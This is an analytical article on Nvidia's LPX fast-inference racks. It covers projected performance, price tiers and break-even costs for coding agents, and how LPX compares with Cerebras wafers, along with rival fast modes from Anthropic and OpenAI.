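Gemma 4 31B suits LPX unusually well. It is dense, and it fits in one rack. Pixel Magazine notes that it can even run on a powerful graphics card at home. But a company that wants a coding agent to handle difficult work will often choose a stronger model. Artificial Analysis gives Gemma a score of 4 on its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests of ability, while open models of similar size have a median of 10. (Cerebras quoted a score of 29 in June, so Artificial Analysis has apparently changed the scale.)

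Many stronger models are mixture-of-experts models with a trillion parameters or more. To run one with LPX, an operator needs several racks or must split the work with GPUs. Tom's Hardware noted that Nvidia did not address speeds at this scale in its talk. The Gemma test did not include the steps most likely to slow such a system, such as sending data between LPUs and GPUs at every full-attention layer.

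For this case, Nvidia offers a projection. A chart in its August technical post shows Vera Rubin NVL72 and LPX together running "GPT-OSS 2T", a hypothetical version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that Nvidia scaled up about 17 times, to 2 trillion parameters. Nvidia's product page also uses a 2-trillion-parameter model, with 400,000 tokens in the KV cache, for its figures on the two fastest tiers of service. The page labels those figures "Projected performance subject to change".

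Part of such a projection may be quite reliable. The compiler fixes the LPUs' schedule in advance, so Nvidia can calculate how long they will take on their share of a model before running it. The record also shows that the links between LPUs work well enough to run a real model at high speed, which Groq never achieved with its second-generation chip.

The uncertain parts are the GPUs, whose timing varies, and the network between the racks. At 1,000 tokens per second without speculative decoding, a model with 60 full-attention layers has 16.7 microseconds per layer. If each crossing between racks took eight microseconds instead of the projected five, hardly any time would remain for calculations, and the system could miss its target.

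Nvidia's later results on large models don't resolve this, because they come from GPUs. Its AgentX result for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 160 tokens per second per user, is for Vera Rubin NVL72. In its post about the result, Nvidia says that the results reflect that rack's performance and mentions the LPU separately, as one of the chips in the wider platform. Nvidia's web page for LPX articles includes a November post with its MLPerf Endpoints results, but the headline credits Vera Rubin NVL72. On 1 December, Nvidia (2026) also proposed using LPX to reduce the delay from decision models in agent security, which is a different job from writing code with a very large model.

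Nvidia has used AgentPerf to compare two older generations of its GPUs. Running the same test on Vera Rubin NVL72, with and without LPX, would show how much speed the LPUs add for a large model and how many fewer agents the system could support as a result.

A fairer comparison with Cerebras on Gemma would need only a public LPX service. Nebius, the first cloud company to adopt the rack, plans to offer one through its inference platform, Token Factory. The October list of Gemma providers did not yet include Nebius.

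## Whether customers will pay more for fast tokens

A fast system produces fewer tokens per megawatt than a slow one, so an operator that buys LPX has to charge more for each token. If a megawatt produces a fifth as many tokens at the higher speed, the operator must charge five times as much per token to earn the same revenue. Nvidia expects prices to rise by much more than output falls. At the August launch, it said cloud companies could charge a premium for tokens this fast, 樊 reported.

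### Nvidia's price tiers

Nvidia bases its projections on five tiers of service.

| Tier | Price per million tokens | Model | Tokens in the KV cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Qwen-3, 235 billion parameters | 32,000 |
| Medium | $3 | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion parameters | 128,000 |
| High | $6 | "GPT-MoE", 2 trillion parameters | 128,000 |
| Premium | $45 | "GPT-MoE", 2 trillion parameters | 400,000 |
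| Ultra | $150 | "GPT-MoE", 2 trillion parameters | 400,000 |

Some of the price increases cover more than speed. Moving from Medium to High also doubles the size of the model, and moving from High to Premium triples the context. Premium and Ultra have the same model and context, so the extra $105 for Ultra must be for speed alone.

Nvidia's projection of up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt is relative to a GB200 NVL72 at 400 tokens per second per user, according to daily.dev's *Inside NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX*, a summary of Nvidia's March technical post. The GB200 is older than the GB300 racks in this year's agent benchmarks, so the projection combines the gain from newer GPUs with the gain from adding LPUs, at a speed where the old rack is probably close to its limit. The factor of 35 doesn't show how much LPX would add for an operator that already plans to buy Vera Rubin.

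Nvidia also projects up to 10 times the revenue per watt, based on projected throughput and its own estimate of what operators could charge for each tier. The result depends on finding enough buyers at those prices. If an operator sells only 30 per cent of the premium tokens its racks could make and leaves the rest of the capacity idle, a tenfold gain becomes threefold. If customers will pay only $12 for the Premium tier, it brings in about a quarter of the projected revenue.

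### What an hour of waiting must be worth

A faster tier is worth buying if the time it saves is worth more than the extra cost. Nvidia's notes on the tiers list models and context lengths but no speeds. The newsletter weijinresearch, in *The Token Economy Has a Speed Problem China Can’t Yet Solve*, describes Huang as arguing in March that prices rise from a few dollars at roughly 50 tokens per second to $150 at 800 and beyond.

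The table assumes speeds of 60 tokens per second for High, 400 for Premium and 1,000 for Ultra. Today's agent tools typically run at about 60, the throughput projection uses 400, and Huang said GPUs reach their limit at 1,000. The table applies the prices to 100,000 output tokens, the number generated in the earlier example's 200-turn session.

| Tier | Cost | Time to generate | Extra cost over the tier above it in the table | Time saved | Break-even value of an hour |
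|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | $0.60 | 27.8 min | | | |
| Premium | $4.50 | 4.2 min | $3.90 | 23.6 min | $10 |
| Ultra | $15.00 | 1.7 min | $10.50 | 2.5 min | $252 |

In general, if a slower tier costs p₁ per million tokens and runs at s₁ tokens per second, and a faster one costs p₂ and runs at s₂, an hour of waiting must be worth at least

v = 0.0036 × (p₂ − p₁) / (1/s₁ − 1/s₂)

The number of tokens cancels out. Tool time doesn't matter either, because the tests take just as long in both tiers. Slow tools make the speed-up less noticeable, but they don't change how much time it saves.

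Premium is a bargain for a developer who costs an employer $100 an hour and has nothing else to do while the agent works, but Ultra isn't worth the extra money. Upgrading from Premium to Ultra costs another $10.50 and saves two and a half minutes, which works out to about $250 an hour. Ultra looks better when compared directly with High, with a break-even value of only $33 an hour, but Premium already saves most of that time.

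Premium is harder to justify if ordinary service gets faster. Vera Rubin racks can already give each user 160 tokens per second on a very large model. If the $6 tier ran at that speed, Premium would save only about six minutes, and the developer's time would have to be worth $37 an hour for it to break even. If the developer spent three-quarters of the wait on other work, such as checking a second agent, the break-even value would rise to about $150 an hour, which is more than the developer costs.

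### When nobody is waiting

For an agent that works overnight, Premium costs $3.90 more and saves 24 minutes, but nobody is waiting for the result. If the machine that runs the agent's tools rents for 50 cents an hour, the customer might also save 20 cents on rent.

The customer could get more for the same money by running the job several times at the slower High tier and keeping the version that passes the most tests. One Premium run costs as much as seven and a half High runs, and one Ultra run costs as much as 25. An operator can decode all of the High runs in one large batch, and they would be done by morning.

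Using the extra speed to think more overnight gets expensive, because each token costs more and the agent generates many more of them. A model running continuously for eight hours would generate 1.7 million tokens in the High tier for about $10, 11.5 million in the Premium tier for $518, and 28.8 million in the Ultra tier for $4,320. The additional thinking would have to be very useful to justify the extra cost.

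Some unattended work is urgent, though. If an online shop loses $5,000 for every hour it is down, an agent looking for the fault should run in the Ultra tier, even if no one is watching. The same goes for an agent that has to stop a fraudulent payment before it clears.

### The price of fast modes

Companies that sell coding models have been testing whether customers will pay more for speed since early 2026. Anthropic introduced a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6, then its leading model, that generated tokens up to 2.5 times faster. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* lists the output price as $150 per million tokens, six times the standard $25, with higher prices for long contexts.

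That is the same price as Nvidia's Ultra tier, but for much less speed. Build Fast with AI's *Claude Opus 4.7 Fast Mode Guide* lists the next version of Opus at roughly 61 tokens per second in standard mode, so fast mode would have reached about 150.

The premium soon fell. By June, Anthropic's *Fast mode* page listed Opus 4.8 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice the standard prices of $5 and $25 given in Finout's *Claude Opus 4.8 Pricing 2026* (2026). Customers had previously paid six times the standard price for the same promised 2.5-fold speedup. In November, Anthropic's *Fast mode* guide for Claude Code listed output at $40 on Opus 5.5 and $80 on its top model, Fable 5.2. The previous version, Fable 5.1, cost $50 at standard speed, according to CloudZero's *GPT-6 pricing*. If Fable 5.2 kept that price, its speed premium is 60 per cent.

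Too few customers may have paid $150, or Anthropic may have found a cheaper way to provide the speed. Either way, the current premium is far below the 7.5-fold jump from High to Premium in Nvidia's tiers, even allowing for the longer context. Anthropic says fast mode runs the same model in a configuration that prioritizes speed over cost. That could mean smaller batches on hardware it already uses, in which case a moderate speed-up doesn't require a special chip.

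Anthropic also charges more for input in fast mode, so agents cost more to run than you would expect from the output price alone. The 200-turn session generates 100,000 tokens but reads about 35 million, nearly all from the cache. On Opus 4.8 at standard speed, the output costs $2.50. If cached input costs a tenth of the usual input price, as it does on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the input costs about $19. Fast mode doubles both, so the session costs $43 instead of $22.

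At 150 tokens per second instead of 60, the session ends about 17 minutes sooner. To justify the price of fast mode, an hour of the developer's time must therefore be worth $78, compared with $9 if only output is counted. At the original sixfold price, the hour would have needed to be worth at least $390. The developer pays double for all that input, but according to Anthropic's *Fast mode* page for API customers, fast mode mainly speeds up output rather than shortening the wait for the first token. An LPX operator could charge extra for output alone, which would make fast service much more attractive for agents.

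Anthropic recommends fast mode for live debugging and quick rounds of code changes. For long autonomous tasks and batch work, it recommends standard speed. Its other rules also suit occasional use:

- Subscribers pay for fast mode separately, even if they have usage left on their plan.
- Business accounts have it switched off until an owner enables it.
- A developer who switches it on in the middle of a conversation pays the full input price for the whole context again. With 150,000 tokens of context on Fable 5.2, that costs $2.40.

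### OpenAI's faster services

OpenAI used Cerebras chips to reach much higher speeds. In February it released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a smaller coding model that generates over 1,000 tokens per second (Techzine, *OpenAI swaps Nvidia for Cerebras with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark*). Developers who used it gave up some capability for speed.

On 13 August, eleven days before Nvidia's LPX announcement, OpenAI offered that kind of speed on a much stronger model. *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship, at up to 750 tokens per second. OpenAI says this is up to 14 times the standard speed, which would put that at about 54 tokens per second.

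OpenAI announced no price for Ultrafast. Standard output from the same model costs $20 per million tokens, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* page. By the break-even formula, a developer whose waiting costs $100 an hour would save money at any premium up to about $480 per million output tokens. OpenAI could therefore charge far more than Nvidia's Ultra price to developers who wait for every token, but it would have to charge much less to attract those who work on something else in the meantime.

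OpenAI suggests uses well beyond coding, including diagnosing system failures, checking financial transactions, answering customers by voice and helping shoppers before they give up on a purchase. In most of these, someone is waiting or a delay costs money. OpenAI also describes researchers who used to start experiments in the evening and read the results in the morning, and it expects them to fit several rounds into a working day. This is a good reason not to assume that all overnight work can wait, since some of it runs overnight only because it is slow. But the experiments themselves have to be quick enough for several to fit into a day.

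The preview is better evidence of interest than of willingness to pay. OpenAI chose the first customers, including the trading firm Jane Street, and tells applicants on its *Stay updated on Ultrafast mode* page that capacity is limited. The service has no public price, and a long waiting list could mean either that many people need it or that OpenAI has few chips for it.

Other companies have made similar choices. Cerebras advertises a partnership with Lovable, whose users build software by describing it to an AI, on its *Frontier Intelligence at Ultrafast Speed* page. OpenAI sells a Fast mode for GPT-6 Astra, according to CloudZero.

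None of these announcements includes usage figures, so the size of the market is unknown. The best indirect evidence of demand is that Anthropic has kept fast mode through several model generations, extended it to Google Cloud and moved it out of research preview on its newest models. This suggests that at least some customers use it. But customers can also spend the money on a better model. Standard GPT-6 Astra costs $10 for input and $50 for output, the same as Opus 4.8 in fast mode.

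### Who has committed to LPX

According to Nvidia's August announcement, Nebius, the first adopter, plans to offer LPX through the same programming interface as its existing service, so developers won't have to rewrite their software. Groq, the second adopter, is working with the server maker Dell to install both LPX and Vera Rubin NVL72. Groq says more than six million developers have built on its cloud. Neither company gave a delivery date.

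Nvidia's launch-day post names only Nebius as an LPX customer. Some reports also list CoreWeave and SpaceXAI, but this seems to be a misreading of the post, which covered several products. According to the post, CoreWeave installed Nvidia's networking equipment and SpaceXAI chose its Vera CPUs.

Nvidia has told investors very little about LPX sales. It gave no revenue figure for the product in its August results. In the headline points of its November results, it reported that Vera Rubin NVL72 had shipped but did not mention LPX. It is therefore unclear whether any customer had received an LPX rack by December, although Nvidia had said in May that production shipments for the whole platform would start in the autumn.

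The GPU racks, by contrast, were selling extremely well. In Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, the largest cloud companies took about a month to bring Vera Rubin into production, half the time the previous generation needed. (Huang's resignation as chief executive had been announced on 12 November.)

Silence about LPX revenue is weak evidence of poor sales, because almost any new product is small beside Nvidia's GPUs. Data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter to October, so a billion dollars of LPX sales would have been less than 1 per cent of it. If LPX earned Nvidia's overall gross margin of about 75 per cent, $23 billion of sales would cover the $17 billion Nvidia paid for Groq's technology and staff, before development costs. Those sales would equal only about a fifth of that quarter's data-centre revenue.

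### Cheap tokens and a small premium market

The main argument against Nvidia's pricing model is that most agent work will go to the cheapest tokens that are good enough. Much of the recent competition has been on price. On 30 July, OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest GPT-5.6 model by 80 per cent and that of the middle one by 20 per cent (*Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*, 2026). It also charges half price for GPT-6 Astra in its Batch and Flex services. Nvidia itself promotes low costs to other customers. NVIDIA's *Highest token cost efficiency accelerator benchmarks* puts the cost of running gpt-oss-120b on its GPUs at two cents per million tokens. That is the cost of running a small model, not the price of using a large one, but it leaves a lot of room for prices below $45.

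Agents may also need less supervision as they improve. A developer who once watched each change might hand over a whole feature and return after lunch. The agent would then generate more tokens, but fewer while someone was waiting for them. Growth in agent use could therefore mostly raise demand for the cheap tiers, even though Nvidia presents it as a reason to buy LPX.

A small premium market could still bring in a lot of money. If an operator sold 95 per cent of its tokens at $3 per million and the other 5 per cent, the fast ones, at $45, the fast tokens would bring in 44 per cent of revenue. They would also cost more to make, so their share of profit could be higher or lower than that. Huang's suggestion that some operators add LPX to about a quarter of their data centre is compatible with most demand going to cheap tokens.

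Finding enough customers to keep the racks busy is a harder problem. For a 2-trillion-parameter model, an operator may need 16 LPX racks before it can serve its first customer. A company like OpenAI or Anthropic could spread that cost over a huge number of users, and it can charge a premium more easily because no one else can sell its model at full strength. Nebius and Groq mainly sell open models, which any other cloud can offer, so a customer who finds the fast tier too expensive can get the same answers more slowly elsewhere. They could start with mid-sized models that fit on a single rack, but developers with the most valuable work are the least likely to settle for a weaker model.

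Nvidia says it built LPX for both model makers and cloud providers that serve open models. The only customers it named in August were cloud providers, but the strongest evidence that people pay for speed comes from the model makers. OpenAI already buys its fastest service from Cerebras. Nvidia announced a collaboration with Cerebras on 1 December.

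## How LPX stands against rival fast-inference chips

A chip competes directly with LPX if it can generate several hundred tokens per second for each user on the models that coding agents use. Most of those models are very large and have to work with contexts of 100,000 tokens or more. Few chips meet these requirements, because a chip that is very fast on a small model with a short prompt may still be unable to run a large one at a reasonable cost.

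Cerebras is the most important rival. Its machines run GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers at up to 750 tokens per second. The model has several trillion parameters, according to Cerebras' *Ultrafast Frontier Inference* (2026).

### A processor the size of a wafer

Cerebras's current wafer-sized processor, the WSE-3, is a grid of 84 identical blocks, with wiring across the strips where a saw would usually cut a wafer into separate chips. Some flaws are inevitable on so much silicon, so Cerebras builds 970,000 small cores, uses 900,000 of them and routes data around the faulty ones. Nearly every wafer ends up usable, according to the SemiAnalysis report *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, May 2026).

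About half of the Cerebras wafer is SRAM, which holds 44 gigabytes. The wafer's cores can read it at 21 petabytes per second. It would take 88 LPUs to hold as much, and together they would read it at about 13 petabytes per second. Like an LPU, the wafer has no HBM. Cerebras sells the wafer, with its power supply and cooling, as a system called the CS-3.

At 8 bits per weight, the 31-billion-parameter model in the August speed test fits on one wafer and leaves 13 gigabytes free, enough for six users with 2-gigabyte KV caches. The cores still have to exchange results in every layer, but those results stay on the wafer.

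The wafer generates text far more slowly than its bandwidth alone would allow. It can read that model's weights in 1.5 microseconds. The arithmetic for one token takes about 4 microseconds more at 15.6 petaflops, the rate Xie and colleagues calculate for ordinary dense models. (Cerebras advertises 125 petaflops, which assumes the chip can skip seven-eighths of the calculations.) But at 1,851 tokens per second, the highest speed Cerebras has announced for the model, each token took 540 microseconds. Moving results between the cores probably takes up much of the remaining time, as communication seems to on LPX.

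### Models that need many wafers

A wafer has plenty of internal bandwidth, but its external links carry only 150 gigabytes per second in total. A single LP30 can carry 1.2 terabytes per second, eight times as much, although it is about a sixtieth of the size.

Cerebras can't easily add more links because every block on the wafer has to be identical. To put more links at the edge, it would have to build them into all 84 blocks, including those in the middle, where they would take up space without connecting to anything.

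Cerebras splits a large model by layer, so only a small amount of data passes from one wafer to the next. The links between wafers are too slow for tensor parallelism, which would require the wafers to exchange data in every layer.

DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and takes up 800 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, so the weights alone need 19 Cerebras wafers. Xie, Shan and Chu (2026) estimate in *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* that an operator would need about 20 systems to run the model with a million-token context, and about 40 to serve 256 requests at once. The 40 systems would cost more than $20 million and draw a megawatt.

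Passing data along a chain of 20 CS-3 wafers adds little delay. Each transfer takes 5 microseconds, so the 19 transfers add 95 microseconds per pass, compared with the 1,333 microseconds between tokens at 750 tokens per second. Keeping all the wafers busy is harder, because the operator needs at least 20 groups of tokens in progress, and their KV caches have to share the SRAM with the weights.

In May, Xie, Nanos and Kan thought Cerebras could serve only fairly small models economically. They expected a model with more than a trillion parameters and a million-token context to run at under 1,000 tokens per second. The speed of OpenAI's August service fits that forecast. The service also proved that Cerebras can run a much larger model than those it then offered to the public, though not that it can do so cheaply.

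### Long contexts and the price of SRAM

The table compares one LPX rack with racks of the current and next Cerebras systems.

| | LPX | CS-3 | CS-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors per rack | 256 LPUs | 2 wafers | 3 wafers |
| SRAM per rack | 128 GB | 88 GB | 132 GB |
| Memory bandwidth per rack | About 40 PB/s | 42 PB/s | 130 PB/s |
| External bandwidth per processor | 1.2 TB/s | 0.15 TB/s | 0.3 TB/s |
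| Delay between processors | 0.35 µs | 5 µs | 2–3 µs |

An LPX rack and a CS-4 rack hold almost the same amount of data, so Nvidia and Cerebras both need many racks for a very large model. The difference in delay matters less than it seems, because Cerebras sends data between wafers about 20 times per pass in the DeepSeek example, while an LPX rack using tensor parallelism on a 60-layer model needs 120 exchanges between chips.

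The two designs differ most in how they handle long contexts. When Nvidia splits each layer between LPUs and GPUs, the KV cache stays in the GPUs' HBM. Cerebras usually keeps the cache on the wafer while it generates tokens. If 100 users each have a 10-gigabyte cache, storing the caches takes the HBM of four Rubin GPUs or the SRAM of 23 wafers.

Nvidia's method uses less memory but takes longer. If each trip between racks takes 5 microseconds, the 120 trips per pass for a model with 60 full-attention layers take 600 microseconds, over six times as long as the transfers along a chain of 20 Cerebras wafers. LPX may therefore be better for serving many users with very long contexts, and Cerebras for serving fewer users who want the highest speed.

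Coding agents use long contexts. Xie, Nanos and Kan collected about 432,000 requests from tools such as Claude Code and Codex, and nearly half had more than 128,000 tokens, which was then the limit on Cerebras's public service. By August, Xie, Shan and Chu expected OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras with a 256,000-token context instead of the full million, to save memory.

Power and cost are harder to compare. Nvidia's main efficiency projection is for an LPX rack and a GPU rack together. As a rough estimate for Cerebras, if the 40 systems in the DeepSeek example gave each of their 256 users 750 tokens per second, they would produce 192,000 tokens per second per megawatt. Vera Rubin NVL72 produced about 410,000 per megawatt in the MLPerf test, at 50 tokens per second per user. Cerebras would then give each user 15 times the speed, with about half the total output. This estimate is optimistic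 because it leaves out prefill, which the GPU result includes.

Xie, Nanos and Kan treat one wafer as comparable to about 50 LP30s, with either option worth around a million dollars. Fifty LP30s have 25 gigabytes of memory and 7.5 petabytes per second of bandwidth, so the wafer would offer 1.8 times the memory and 2.8 times the bandwidth for about the same price. These are round numbers, and neither company's prices for large customers are public.

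### The CS-4 and LPX's lead

Cerebras announced the CS-4 on 18 August, six days before Nvidia said LPX was in full production. It has the same kind of wafer and the same 44 gigabytes of SRAM as the CS-3, but runs at twice the clock speed. Futurum Group's *Cerebras CS-4 Makes the Rack the New Chip by Doubling Power* (2026) reported that shipments would begin that quarter.

Doubling the clock speed should help more than doubling only the memory bandwidth, because the cores also calculate and exchange results faster. Xie, Shan and Chu expect nearly twice the tokens per second for each user. At that rate, the CS-4 would run the mid-sized test model at about 3,700 tokens per second, up from the CS-3's best announced speed of 1,851 and slightly above LPX's record of 3,431. LPX may therefore lose its lead on that model when the first CS-4s are delivered, though the 3,700 figure is only an estimate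 and Cerebras didn't state the context length for the CS-3's speed.

For the largest models, Xie, Shan and Chu expect about 4,000 tokens per second on the CS-4 and 2,000 on the CS-3. These estimates seem high, since OpenAI promises only up to 750 on the systems it uses now. Doubling OpenAI's figure to 1,500 would still exceed the 1,000 that Buck gave for LPX and Vera Rubin together.

Cerebras also claims that the CS-4 produces ten times as many tokens per watt as the CS-3, according to ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Talks Going Rack-Scale with Their WSEs at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). The new wafer can't explain that gain. A CS-4 rack with three wafers draws 125 to 135 kilowatts, or about 43 per wafer, compared with 23 for a CS-3. Xie, Shan and Chu therefore expect little or no improvement per watt. Cerebras may be including the benefit of moving prefill to other chips, which it has separately estimated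 as fivefold.

Neither Nvidia nor Cerebras can rely on future manufacturing processes to provide much more SRAM. Cerebras's third wafer has 44 gigabytes, up from 40 on its second, and SRAM cells have almost stopped shrinking since then. Both companies plan to stack memory instead. Nvidia's LP40 is due to have extra SRAM on top of the chip, and Cerebras is designing a later system, the CS-6, with DRAM on top of the wafer.

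### OpenAI's order

OpenAI's agreement with Cerebras is the largest known purchase of fast inference. In January the companies announced that Cerebras would provide 750 megawatts of computing power in stages through 2028. Sources told Bloomberg that the deal was worth more than $10 billion (*OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing*, 2026). Gardizy and Pau later reported twice that amount in *OpenAI to Spend More Than $20 Billion on Cerebras Chips*.

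The higher figure is closer to Cerebras's filings, which listed $24.6 billion of contracted future revenue at the end of 2025. Nearly all of it was from OpenAI, according to Xie, Nanos and Kan. Some of that money will just reimburse Cerebras for rent, electricity and other data-centre costs. OpenAI also has an option to buy another 1,250 megawatts.

If all 750 megawatts went to CS-3 racks, each rated at 55 kilowatts for two systems, OpenAI would get about 27,000 wafers. At 40 wafers for every 256 requests, those wafers could serve roughly 170,000 requests at once on a model the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which would be large for a premium service but small compared with ChatGPT.

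OpenAI has reasons besides speed to buy from Cerebras. OpenAI lent Cerebras $1 billion, which Cerebras can repay in computing capacity without paying interest. OpenAI also received warrants for 33.4 million Cerebras shares at almost no cost. Most of them vest as Cerebras delivers capacity and OpenAI pays for it. Xie and colleagues value the warrants at up to $2.74 billion, or a discount of about 10 per cent on the order.

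Even with that discount, OpenAI has committed far more money to Cerebras than any customer is known to have committed to LPX. Nvidia could still win some of OpenAI's business. SemiAnalysis reported in August that OpenAI was evaluating both companies' systems.

### Amazon, AMD and SambaNova

Cerebras was looking for chips to handle prefill well before its agreement with Nvidia. In March it announced a plan with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, to use Trainium 3, Amazon's AI chip. Trainium processes the input and sends the KV cache over Amazon's network to a Cerebras CS-3, which generates the answer. Amazon said using the CS-3 only for decode would greatly increase its capacity. By November, AWS had early access to the software for this arrangement. The companies have promised thousands of tokens per second but not published a measured speed for the pair.

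Talpade (2026) reported in *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference* that Cerebras built a similar system by moving prefill to AMD Instinct GPUs on a public service running gpt-oss-120b. Throughput per megawatt rose fivefold, and users received tokens as fast as before.

The size of that gain suggests that the wafer is poorly suited to prefill. The new system also uses power for the GPUs, so each wafer must have produced at least five times as many tokens as before. If traffic was similar, prefill had been using at least four-fifths of the wafers' capacity. Talpade compared the same service before and after the change, on a single day, so some of the gain could have come from heavier demand in the later period.

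Agents need a lot of prefill even when caching works well. In the *TraceLab* logs, the cache still left about 12 input tokens to process for every output token. A wafer that handles both prefill and decode uses much of its expensive SRAM bandwidth on prefill, which a GPU can do more cheaply.

AMD also sells GPUs for the whole inference job, but at the speeds it has published, they compete more with Nvidia's GPUs than with LPX. AMD reported results for its MI355X on MiniMax-M3, an open model, at 60 to 150 tokens per second per user. Output per GPU fell from about 5,000 tokens per second at the slow end to 300 at the fast end, while output from Nvidia's B300 fell from 3,900 to 200. AMD ran the MI355X with 4-bit numbers and the B300 with 8-bit numbers, which probably accounts for some of the MI355X's lead. Both chips lost about 95 per cent of their output as the speed per user rose, which is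 the problem Nvidia built LPX to solve.

SambaNova runs Gemma 4 31B at 488 tokens per second, which is much faster than most agents run today but only about a quarter of Cerebras's best speed on the same model.

### Buying both racks from one company

Nvidia sells LPX to companies that already buy its GPUs, so the rack doesn't need to beat Cerebras at everything. LPX uses the same rack design as Vera Rubin NVL72, and Nvidia schedules work across both with Dynamo. Nvidia also supplies the processors, storage and network around them. An operator's existing programs in CUDA, Nvidia's software platform for GPUs, keep running on the GPUs. The LPUs depend on their own compiler, so CUDA helps LPX less than it helps another Nvidia GPU.

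The shared rack design could save an operator a lot of building work. Each CS-3 needs about 100 litres of cooling water a minute, nearly three times as much per kilowatt as Nvidia's GPU racks. The water also has to be cooler. Cerebras supplies it at about 21°C at its Oklahoma data centre, whereas an NVL72 rack accepts water at up to 45°C. In many climates an operator can cool water to 45°C without chillers. Xie, Nanos and Kan expect the CS-4 to need much less water per kilowatt, which would remove part of this advantage.

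However, buying both racks from Nvidia doesn't avoid the main risk of owning two kinds of hardware. An operator still has to choose how many of each to buy and then use them for five years or more. Xie, Shan and Chu point out that agents' needs have already shifted twice, first when reasoning models increased the amount of decode and then when better caching reduced the amount of prefill. An operator that owns only GPUs can move them between prefill and decode.

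LPX is especially inflexible for very large models. If demand for the fast service falls by half, an operator with 16 racks for a 2-trillion-parameter model can't switch off eight of them, because the rest would hold only half of the model. The operator could use the racks for smaller models, if customers wanted those. The Vera Rubin racks would be much easier to reuse, since they can serve ordinary requests on their own.

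Cerebras's customers face the same risk, and they also have to deal with another supplier. This gives Nvidia an advantage with companies that have standardized on its equipment. That advantage probably matters less than speed and price to a customer as large as OpenAI, which can afford engineers for several kinds of chip.

### The collaboration with Cerebras

On 1 December, Nvidia gave Cerebras part of that advantage. The two companies announced a multiyear collaboration in which Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 racks handle prefill, CS-3 systems handle decode, and Dynamo directs requests between them. Nvidia said the system was for the "premium range of the inference market", where it also hopes to sell LPX.

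After a GPU processes an agent's input, it has to send the KV cache to Cerebras's wafers. The company's KVPortal software runs on the GPUs and writes the cache directly into the Cerebras system's memory over Ethernet. GeekRadar's *NVIDIA and Cerebras split an AI answer between two machines* (2026) identifies this transfer as a possible weak point, because long inputs produce large caches and the user has to wait for them to arrive.

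Transferring the cache should usually add little delay. At 150 gigabytes per second, a 2-gigabyte cache takes 13 milliseconds to reach one wafer. A 10-gigabyte cache for a model on 20 wafers could take as little as 3.3 milliseconds, because each wafer needs only the part for its own layers. A median coding turn of 214 tokens takes 285 milliseconds to generate at 750 tokens per second, so the 13-millisecond transfer would add about 5 per cent. The system may have to repeat the transfer on every turn if the wafers discard the cache while the agent runs its tools. A congested network would cause longer delays.

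Cerebras plans to offer the service through its own cloud by the end of the year, and the companies said installation in customers' data centres had begun. They intend to add Vera Rubin NVL72 and Cerebras's CS-4 and CS-5 in 2027. Cerebras aims for the CS-5 to generate 5,000 tokens per second on the largest models. The companies are exploring whether Cerebras could use Nvidia's rack design and NVLink Fusion, which opens Nvidia's fast chip-to-chip connection to other companies' processors.

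Voltgrid News' *Cerebras-NVIDIA Collaboration* (2026) noted that Cerebras and Nvidia gave no speed or power figures, named no customers, and didn't say how many GPUs each wafer needs. The companies claimed more throughput per megawatt, but Cerebras's fivefold gain came from AMD's GPUs and may not carry over to Nvidia's.

### Why Nvidia would help a rival

The companies' explanation is that demand for fast inference is growing and that meeting it takes more than one kind of chip. Buck said that agents are driving demand for "faster — and new — inference workloads", and Sean Lie, Cerebras's chief technology officer, said that developers benefit from using both designs together. There is good evidence of demand for Cerebras's systems. Futurum Group put Cerebras's order backlog at $25.4 billion in August, and OpenAI has had to limit access to its Ultrafast service. But most of that backlog comes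 from one customer, and strong demand doesn't by itself explain why Nvidia would help a competitor meet it.

Investors saw the deal mainly as good news for Cerebras. Its shares rose about 20 to 25 per cent that day, after closing 46 per cent below their May offering price the day before. The Barclays analyst Tom O'Malley, quoted in Inquisitr's round-up of the coverage, *Cerebras shares jump more than 19% on multiyear AI inference deal* (2026), said the deal helps disprove the idea that Cerebras's product has "some technology flaw" and expected it to bring the company more customers. Peddie (2026), in *Cerebras and Nvidia split the inference job*, described the two companies as former rivals that now share a plan for racks.

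Nvidia's clearest benefit is that it can sell GPUs to Cerebras's customers. Cerebras needs another chip for prefill to use its wafers efficiently, and it had already made agreements with AMD and Amazon. Without a deal of its own, Nvidia risked losing both prefill and decode to other companies. The arrangement also gives operators a new use for GB300 racks, which are much less efficient than Vera Rubin at generating tokens. Voltgrid News pointed out that operators can switch the GPUs to other work when there is less prefill to do.

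How much Nvidia will earn this way depends on the ratio of GPUs to wafers. Xie, Nanos and Kan estimated that 24 CS-3 systems cost about as much as five GB300 racks, so 40 would cost about as much as eight. Nvidia would get about a tenth of the combined spending if an operator needed one GB300 rack for those 40 systems, and about a third if it needed four.

The deal could also be a hedge in case LPX disappoints. Cerebras already has a very large model running for customers, while Nvidia has published only projections for LPX on models of that size. If LPX proves slow or too expensive for models that large, Nvidia will still have a part in the fast systems that customers buy instead.

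There is little evidence that Nvidia has lost confidence in LPX, though. It paid $17 billion for Groq's technology and staff, it plans new LPUs for 2027 and 2028, and it proposed another use for LPX on the day it announced the collaboration with Cerebras. The companies disclosed no financial terms, so it isn't clear that Nvidia has committed much money to Cerebras. Nvidia's wish to sell GPUs is enough to explain the deal, and any protection against problems with LPX may just be a side effect.

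For now, LPX and the Cerebras systems overlap only partly, because the Cerebras systems work with GB300 and Nvidia sells LPX to go with Vera Rubin. They will compete more directly in 2027, when a company with Vera Rubin racks should be able to choose LPX or Cerebras for decode and run either one through Dynamo. Nvidia will sell the GPUs in either case, but it will earn money from the decode hardware only if the customer chooses LPX.
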